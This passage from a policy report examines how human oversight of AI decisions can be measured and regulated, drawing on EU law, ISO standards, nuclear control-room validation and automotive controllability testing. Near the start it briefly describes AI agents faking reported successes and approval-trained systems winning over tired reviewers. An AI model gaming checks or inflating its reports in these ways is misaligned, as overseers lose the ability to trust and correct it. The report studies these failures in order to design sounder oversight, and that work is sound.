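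A quota for the number of reviews can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends five hundred. In its model the reviewer tires, so safety peaks before every action is reviewed, then falls as more are sent. This is a simulation and not a study of real reviewers, so an agency can't use it to find where the peak lies.

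A measure can degrade without anyone cheating. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how training a system on users' approval can reward whatever gets tired people to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Approval then rises as scrutiny falls, so the paper recommends checking approval rates against independent measures of oversight. Written rules have a similar problem. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) argues that when a model interprets the policy it must obey, regulatory language and tidy formatting accompany real compliance in normal conditions but diverge from it under stress.

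### Whether a set of measures holds up better

Several measures should be harder to game than one, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a condition under which this is true. It considers AI agents that are rewarded for the successes they report and several checks that each catch some false reports. If a report that fails any check earns no worthwhile reward, the share of reports that an agent can profitably fake is at most the product of the checks' miss rates. Three checks that each miss half of false reports would leave at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

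The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the benefits agency verifies its oversight by auditing files, surveying officers and counting documented reasons for each decision. These checks all depend on what the officers choose to write, so officers who filled in the forms without reading the claims would pass all three, and the limit would be closer to 50 per cent than to 12.5. Planted errors, successful appeals and a timed drill with the suspend button are much harder to fake together because they come from different people and events.

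Pairing measures that trade off against each other, such as the detection rate and the false override rate, also helps, because only better judgment improves both. This would have made the problem with the override quota easy to see, since System A's detection rate would have risen from 20 to 23 per cent while its false override rate almost tripled.

If the agency averages these measures and sets a target for the average, most of this protection disappears, because staff can concentrate on whichever part is easiest to improve. In the cyber weapons index, introducing complete logs where there were none adds 0.10 to the total, as much as raising the override score by a third of its range. A developer who finds logging easier than building a reliable way to abort an attack therefore has more reason to add logs. The OECD handbook notes that a geometric mean gives more reason than an average to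 work on the weakest part, and separate minimum levels give more still.

Researchers have not settled how much combining measures generally helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows mathematically that the outcome can depend heavily on how a measure's error relates to the real goal. It leaves open how to design robust combinations.

An agency can also reduce the pressure on staff to game its measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that data on how people review can turn into workplace surveillance. It suggests responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. An officer who knows that a low detection rate will get her a shorter queue has less reason to hide it than one who expects a reprimand.

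## How laws and standards test human control

An agency can choose whether to respond to an officer's low detection rate with a shorter queue or a reprimand, but courts and regulators decide what they will accept as evidence of human control. The rules on human control mostly concern the system's design and the organisation's documents. Few require anyone to test the people involved, and almost none sets a numerical requirement.

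In the table, "behaviour" means what people and systems do when someone tests or observes them.

| Rule | Force | What an assessor mainly examines | Measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but not yet applicable | Design and documents | Two people must confirm a biometric match; otherwise none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Documents and management routines | The organisation chooses its own |
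| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | Design, and behaviour when control changes hands | Properties to verify, with no pass mark |
| US NIST framework | Voluntary | Documents | The organisation chooses its own |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Behaviour in the individual decision | None |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Design and documents, with audits of behaviour | None |
| UN report on autonomous weapons | Not binding | Design and command arrangements | None |

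None of these rules requires an organisation to prove results, meaning that fewer people come to harm with the human review than without it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the fraud system in the running example would almost certainly count. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

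- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Article sets only one numerical requirement, which applies to systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

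Article 14's list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by knowledge of the situation and power to change it. But a provider can claim that overseers have the listed abilities without testing whether they do. To show that overseers remain aware of automation bias, a provider could offer a slide from a training course or the detection rate of 50 trained officers. The article doesn't specify which would be enough.

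Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, includes a summary of the law by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. She notes that the Act contains few technical specifications and leaves the choice of oversight measures mainly to the provider. The provider can build the measures into the system or pass them on as instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

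Article 9 comes closer to requiring measurement, because providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. A provider could include the reviewers' detection rate among those metrics but is not required to. For most stand-alone systems, the provider also carries out the legally required assessment without an outside body.

These duties do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside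 products that EU safety law already covers.

The delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. So if this standard calls for a manual and a stop button, most providers will supply those and test little else.

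A working group of lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, and that legal criteria alone can't settle it. If a drafting committee declines to set a threshold, each provider has to make that judgement, and providers have an interest in a low threshold.

What counts as a safe stop is also open to interpretation. The seminar's group on hiring systems had trouble defining a "safe state" for a system that doesn't act in real time. At the benefits agency, pressing the suspend button could mean that all payments continue until someone has checked the flags, or that the agency freezes every claim in the queue. Software engineers could call either one a successful halt, so a useful test would record what happens to the families' payments as well as whether the software stops.

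### Rules in other places

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, cover management and engineering in separate documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify the system, but the organisation decides what to monitor and how. A certificate is therefore evidence that an agency has a process for judging its oversight, but it gives little information about whether officers catch errors.

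ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes between machine and person, what resources the handover requires, and how to verify all this. An organisation that followed it would have good reason to run timed drills with its stop button. ISO and IEC have also been working on guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105.

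The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that adopt it define, assess and document their oversight processes, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. They also involve assessors who did not build the system. The framework sets no acceptable level of risk, but it advises organisations to document the risks that they can't or won't measure. If an agency had never checked whether its officers notice wrong flags, following this advice would mean recording that fact, which might prompt a manager to order the check.

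The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a British data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. When such a decision has significant effects, the organisation must tell the person concerned and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The test concerns what a person did in a particular case, so a log showing approval after 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, would count heavily against an organisation. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, though ministers can specify kinds of involvement that do or don't count as meaningful.

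An agency owes families fewer of these safeguards when its officers are meaningfully involved in a decision, so it has a reason to exaggerate the officers' role. It would be tempted to classify a decision as human when the officers' review was superficial, which is also when the safeguards matter most to families.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight still works, since people who approve many actions become prone to automation bias. An organisation could meet that recommendation by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors, or by surveying them on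 whether they feel attentive.

### Four words in the weapons talks

UN negotiators have twice dropped requirements that engineers could test. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to a deletion from an earlier draft. The deleted text would have required states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, and limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements.

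ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments on a draft that again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, in paragraph 39(c). The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists that draft as circulated on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee. The final report does not include the four terms.

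An inspector could still check some of the December elements, such as limits on duration, area and engagements, by reading a mission plan or the weapon's settings. To test whether commanders can anticipate a weapon's effects, the inspector would have to ask them to predict the results of a series of trials and compare the predictions with what happened. Even a commander who had signed every document in the chain of command might predict badly.

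States also disagree about what they have accepted. Türkiye said in another UN transcript that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Anews reports that the expert group may recommend whether the new instrument should be binding within its two-year mandate. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately, as 163 states had urged in October. Meanwhile, each government can decide what it would accept as evidence of its own control.

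### How nuclear regulators test a control room

Regulators in older fields have faced the same difficulty, with higher stakes and more experience. When a company applies to build or modify a nuclear power plant in the United States, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review whether people will be able to run it safely. They use NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). A central step is to put operators through scenarios in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room and take several kinds of measurements.

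| Measure | In the control room | Nearest equivalent at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | How the plant's functions, systems and components perform | Wrong decisions that reach families |
| Primary tasks | Whether operators notice, diagnose and deal with a problem, and how quickly | Detection rate and false override rate |
| Secondary tasks | Time operators spend finding displays and arranging screens | Time officers spend looking for the claim file |
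| Situation awareness | How closely operators' understanding matches the plant's real condition | Whether an officer knows why the system flagged a claim |
| Workload | Mental and physical demands | Flags per hour and their difficulty |
| Physical fit | Whether operators can see displays and reach controls | Whether an officer can find the suspend button |

The applicant must label each measure as *pass/fail* or *diagnostic*, and NRC staff review the choice. Pass/fail measures decide whether the test has validated the design, while diagnostic measures help explain why operators did well or badly. If a pass/fail measure reveals a problem, the applicant must resolve it before the NRC accepts the design. The applicant lists problems found through diagnostic measures and either corrects them or justifies leaving them. The applicant must also consider their cumulative effect, since several tolerable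 problems can together make a task dangerous.

The distinction would help in comparing Systems A and B, where System B failed a minimum level for trust although its reviewers caught four times as many errors as System A's. If trust were a diagnostic measure, the low score would have led someone to ask the reviewers what they disliked about System B, and approval would have depended on other measures.

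Applicants also have to explain where each pass mark comes from. The NRC recognises four bases, and all of them would work for an AI system.

- *Requirement*: engineers calculate what the plant needs. An agency could start from the number of wrong decisions it is prepared to accept. If that were 250 in 10,000, System B would fail at any detection rate, because its reviewers' wrong overrides alone come to 300.
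- *Benchmark*: the new system must match an existing one that people already regard as acceptable, such as the agency's error rate before it introduced AI.
- *Norm*: the comparison is with many earlier systems.
- *Expert judgement*: specialists set the level.

A benchmark is easier to defend than a round figure like 80 per cent, but it carries over any faults of the old system. An agency that had wrongly cut off many families before it used AI could keep doing so and still meet the benchmark.

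The rules for running the test guard against most of the ways an organisation could bias the results in its own favour. Members of the validation team may work for the applicant but must never have helped design the system. The participating operators can't be designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked because they perform well. The applicant trains them until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. Someone other than the original analyst checks the data analysis. When two measures of the same thing disagree, such as a questionnaire and an observer's rating of situation awareness, the applicant has to find out why.

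The result is still an inference from a simulator, and *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out four kinds of validity it needs. The simulator must represent the real plant, the measures must represent real performance, the test design must not distort the results, and the statistics must support the conclusion. The current guide says applicants should document limitations, such as the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety. For a benefits officer with a daily quota, that conflict may be the main reason she misses errors, so a test without the quota would not measure how she performs in her actual job.

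O'Hara described the method's unresolved problems at a 2015 workshop of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In the agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), he lists how to choose the measures that decide a pass, how to set criteria for mental states, how to draw conclusions across many measures and scenarios, and how much testing is enough. So the field, which began using these review criteria in the 1990s, hasn't solved how to combine measures. Applicants must choose a way to combine them openly and defend that choice.

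Samples are small as well. Idaho National Laboratory used two control room supervisors and two reactor operators in one validation of a new digital control system. If those four had been independent trials and all had succeeded, the result would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was at least 47 per cent. Such a test can reveal a bad design, because experts watch every mistake closely, but it can't establish how often crews will fail. One remedy O'Hara discusses is to concentrate on decisions at the edge of what people and machine can handle, where a weakness is most likely to appear. An AI company could do the same by planting mainly hard errors, but it should then not report the result as the detection rate for ordinary work.

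### Twenty drivers without a crash

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, requires engineers to rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, which is whether a person can avert harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes these ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure reflects how often the situation arises and goes up to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and refers to an average trained driver in suitable condition.

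For dangerous combinations, the sum of the three class numbers determines the safety level. A total of 10 (S3, E4 and C3) requires ASIL D, the strictest level for the car's hardware and software, and each point below 10 lowers the level by one step. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation therefore needs ASIL D if drivers can hardly control it, ASIL C if at least 90 per cent of them can (class C2), and ASIL B if at least 99 per cent can (C1). A manufacturer that claims drivers can control a fault may build the component to a lower standard, so the claim needs evidence.

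An industry code of practice from 2009 describes a test for C2. At least 20 ordinary drivers experience the fault, and all of them must avoid the crash. If only 85 per cent of all drivers could do so, the chance that 20 in a row would succeed is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4 per cent. Twenty successes therefore support a figure of at least 85 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence. The general formula for a test with no failures is

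n = log(1 − γ) ÷ log(μ)

where n is the number of drivers, γ the confidence required and μ the share of drivers to be demonstrated. It gives 19 drivers for 85 per cent, so 20 includes one to spare.

Weitzel (2013) explains the rule's weakness in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*. A manufacturer would need 29 drivers to demonstrate the 90 per cent that defines C2, but the code accepts 85 per cent. Demonstrating 99 per cent for C1 would take 299 drivers and no failures, which the code considers too much effort. Experts therefore commonly decide between C1 and C2 by judgement, so C1, the stronger claim about drivers, is often not tested directly.

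The test is also hard on good designs, as the chance of 20 successes in a row shows.

| Share of all drivers who can avoid the crash | Chance of passing with 20 drivers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A fault that 95 per cent of drivers can handle would fail the test almost two times in three. The manufacturer might then be tempted to try again with new drivers. If only 85 per cent of drivers can handle the fault, five attempts give an 18 per cent chance of at least one pass, so the test protects the public only if the manufacturer has to report every attempt. Organisations that plant errors to test reviewers have the same temptation to repeat a failed test.

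Weitzel identifies a subtler way to get a favourable rating. Engineers assess a fault in particular situations, such as driving on a wet motorway at night beside a lorry. The more details they specify, the rarer each situation becomes. This lowers its exposure rating and therefore the required safety level, even though the car is the same. An AI provider could similarly divide its system's errors into many narrow types and report that each is too rare to need human review. A standard can prevent this by fixing the categories in advance.

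The standard assumes a driver in good condition, so the test doesn't cover tired or distracted people. That may be defensible for driving, where law and custom require people to stay alert. It would be a poor assumption for someone who checks a very reliable AI system all day, because the job itself is boring.

The standard is stricter when no driver is available. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that controllability in a self-driving car is generally rated C3, because the person inside may be blind, untrained or otherwise unable to take over. The rating then assumes no help from a human, and the system must meet the strictest level required for the severity and exposure involved. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's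 own fallback capability and other road users' ability to predict what it will do. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, which belongs to Daimler Truck. The change may describe the risk of a driverless lorry better, but a rating of high controllability would no longer be evidence that any person controls the vehicle.

Cars that share the driving with a person are harder to assess, and Dutch officials are considering whether to include human factors in vehicle approval. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) examined one such factor for them, mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands what the car is currently doing. They compared several ways of measuring mode confusion and found that none captured all of it. Drivers may misread a questionnaire, and a slow takeover may come from tiredness rather than confusion. Eye trackers,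 heart monitors and additional tasks that interrupt the drive can disturb the behaviour being recorded. They therefore suggest combining methods, for example by testing what drivers know about the system and also recording where they look and how they drive. As is usual with combined measures, such a test takes longer and is hard to scale up.

### When a mandate requires the impossible

The AI rules have no equivalent of C3. Article 14 requires a provider to make effective oversight possible, but it has no rule for cases where people turn out to be unable to oversee the system. Ben Green's influential 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms look legitimate, because officials can point to the human who checks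 the output.

A legal requirement for an overseer can also turn her into a moral crumple zone. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar illustrated this with a fictional story about Otto, a border guard whose job AI systems reduce to a formality. New oversight rules meant to ensure human responsibility don't give him any power back, and he burns out. The specialists in human oversight who made up the story evidently found it a plausible result of their own field's proposals.

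The law places its duties on companies and public bodies, not on the individual overseer. The deployer must ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, so an agency that put an officer in Otto's position would be in breach. But the officer may lose her job long before a court considers her employer's duties, and a complaint that her support was inadequate would be hard to prove if nobody had measured her performance.

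Defenders of mandates can also argue that people do more than catch errors. An officer can listen to a family, explain a decision and reverse it when new facts emerge. British law values the right to human intervention for this reason. The argument supports having a person available for appeals, but not counting that person as protection against wrong flags, and the reviewers of System A made the outcome worse.

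Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before using the algorithm. ISO 26262 suggests a rule that is close to Srivastava's and easier to write into a technical standard. An organisation that couldn't show by tests that its human review works would have to show that the system was safe enough without it. Some systems would fail to meet this requirement. The legal working group at Dagstuhl left open whether the AI Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk areas, and this rule would give a practical answer for each case.

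### What the Dagstuhl seminar would measure

A working group at the seminar proposed measures of oversight at several levels, which Langer and colleagues list.

| Level | Measures the group proposed |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall indicators of success, costs |
| Overseers | Knowledge of the field, the AI model and the oversight task; motivation; efficiency; mental load |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
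| Support tools | How easy they are to interpret, how well they detect problems, how well they predict |
| Interventions | Effectiveness, time to resolution, coverage of delegation, agreement with protocols |

The list is broader than any of the AI rules above. It includes a comparison of performance with and without oversight, which would have exposed the problem with System A, and it includes motivation, which covers the "fitting intentions" that Article 14 omits. The levels leave out the people whom the decisions affect, although the group presents the framework as comprehensive. No measure in the list covers whether a family can find out who decided its case or get the decision reversed. The group also set no thresholds and did not rank the measures, so an organisation could report good documentation and fast interventions and put off comparing performance with and without oversight.

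### Designing a standard without a single metric

A standard for AI oversight could combine the nuclear industry's distinction between deciding and diagnosing, the car industry's refusal to count drivers who can't act as a safeguard, and the broader list from Dagstuhl. The next table shows one version for the benefits agency, with illustrative minimum levels.

| Family of measure | Role | Illustrative rule |
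|---|---|---|
| Accountability-chain integrity | Pass/fail | At least 95% of sampled chains complete and true, including time and authority |
| Error detection | Pass/fail | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate above 60%, and more than half of overrides right |
| Command compliance | Pass/fail | In every drill, the system stops and payments continue within an hour |
| Outcomes | Pass/fail | Fewer wrong decisions with the review than without it |
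| Trust, operator compliance, workload | Diagnostic | A sudden change or extreme value leads to an inquiry |

System A would fail on error detection and outcomes, so its agency would have to rethink the review. System B would pass both but fail on its records, since only 86 per cent of its chains are complete, and its agency would have to fix its record-keeping. The drawback of separate minimum levels is that a small difference can decide the result, so that an office at 94 per cent fails and one at 95 passes. Regulators can soften this by giving an office that narrowly misses a level for its records a deadline to improve, as long as they don't do the same for a broken stop button.

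The evidence should come from several kinds of sources, so that tidy notes alone aren't enough to pass. The sketch uses files, planted errors, timed drills and appeals. If rules accept documents as evidence for every family of measures, tidy notes could be enough to pass, even if the rules list many measures.

Direct tests take time and money, so a standard has to specify when they are required. That can reasonably depend on how serious the harm would be and how hard it would be to undo. An agency that uses AI in decisions to stop a family's only income should have to test its reviewers, while one that uses it to sort incoming letters could rely on documents and spot checks. Similarly, under the nuclear guide, an applicant may not need a new simulator test for a minor change that barely affects workload or the likelihood of error. The organisation shouldn't classify its harms alone, because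 it saves money by rating them as minor.

Nobody who built the system or manages its reviewers should measure the result. Outside auditors could do it, but they are expensive and depend on the client for their fees. The nuclear rule, which lets validators work for the same employer as the designers but never on the same project, is cheaper and easier to apply to a large agency. However, validators may still want their colleagues' project to succeed. Where the potential harm is grave, a regulator could repeat a sample of the tests itself. Publishing the number of tests an organisation has run, including the failures, would prevent it from reporting only its best attempt.

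Test results will sometimes conflict, and an organisation that can choose between them afterwards will choose the favourable one. A standard can prevent this by setting two rules in advance. The first is that a diagnostic measure never outweighs a pass/fail one, so high trust can't make up for a poor detection rate. The second is that if two measures of the same ability conflict, the lower figure applies until someone explains the difference. For example, if officers catch 90 per cent of planted errors but a review of old files suggests that they missed half of the real ones, the organisation must use the 50 per cent figure.

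This strictness means that a good office can fail by chance. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of the four pass/fail families through bad luck, and the results are independent, it has a 19 per cent chance of failing at least one. Allowing one repeat of a failed test with fresh cases reduces this to about 1 per cent. But the repeat also raises a bad office's chance of passing a test by luck, for example from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Regulators have to decide whether it is worse to fail a good office or pass a bad one. Where households may lose their income, regulators might allow the repeat only after the office has changed something.

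Finally, a test result should expire. A new version of the model, a different cut-off score or a higher quota should trigger a new test of the affected families. A yearly test would catch slower changes, such as officers becoming used to a reliable system. The last of the NRC's twelve elements for reviewing a plant's human factors work is monitoring human performance. The thresholds also need review, since a level that only the best offices could reach at first may become easy, or may prove unrelated to harm. The delays and miss rates that Apollo Research wants AI companies to publish could provide evidence for setting the thresholds.

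### Small deployers

Tests of this kind suit a national agency better than a clinic with one reviewer. If the reviewer checks ten AI recommendations a day and one in 50 is a planted error, she will take 295 working days to see 59 planted errors. Catching all 59 could show that she misses fewer than 5 per cent, but by then the clinic will probably have a new version of the system. Preparing 59 realistic cases could also take more staff time than the clinic saves by using AI.

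Exempting small organisations would solve the problem for them but not for their patients, because a wrong recommendation is as harmful in a clinic as in a hospital. An exemption could also encourage large organisations to move risky decisions to small contractors. But requiring full testing might lead small clinics to abandon systems that help their patients, or to keep using them unofficially.

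Clinics that use the same system could share a test and one set of cases. If 30 clinics each plant two errors, they reach 60 in about ten working days. After the earlier correction for similar results from the same reviewer, with ρ at 0.2, the 60 errors count as about 50 independent ones. If the reviewers catch all 60, the result supports a miss rate below about 6 per cent for the group. Two errors per clinic are far too few to show which clinic has an inattentive reviewer.

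The provider is the natural choice to organise the tests, because it has records of the errors its system has made elsewhere and can spread the cost over all its customers. An independent tester would have to choose the cases and hold the results, since the provider benefits from easy cases. It would still be uncertain how well the results apply to a particular clinic. Nuclear engineers have the same problem when they validate a standard control room in one country and build it in another, and O'Hara lists it among the difficulties companies have reported.

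The clinic would then have to check only what the shared test can't cover. It would confirm that its reviewer has as much time per case, the same information and the same freedom to disagree as the people in the test, and it would run its own stop drill. If the test gave reviewers five minutes per case and the clinic allows one, the clinic can't use the result. The clinic could give its reviewer more time, or treat the system as if nobody were checking it and use it only for decisions where that is acceptable.
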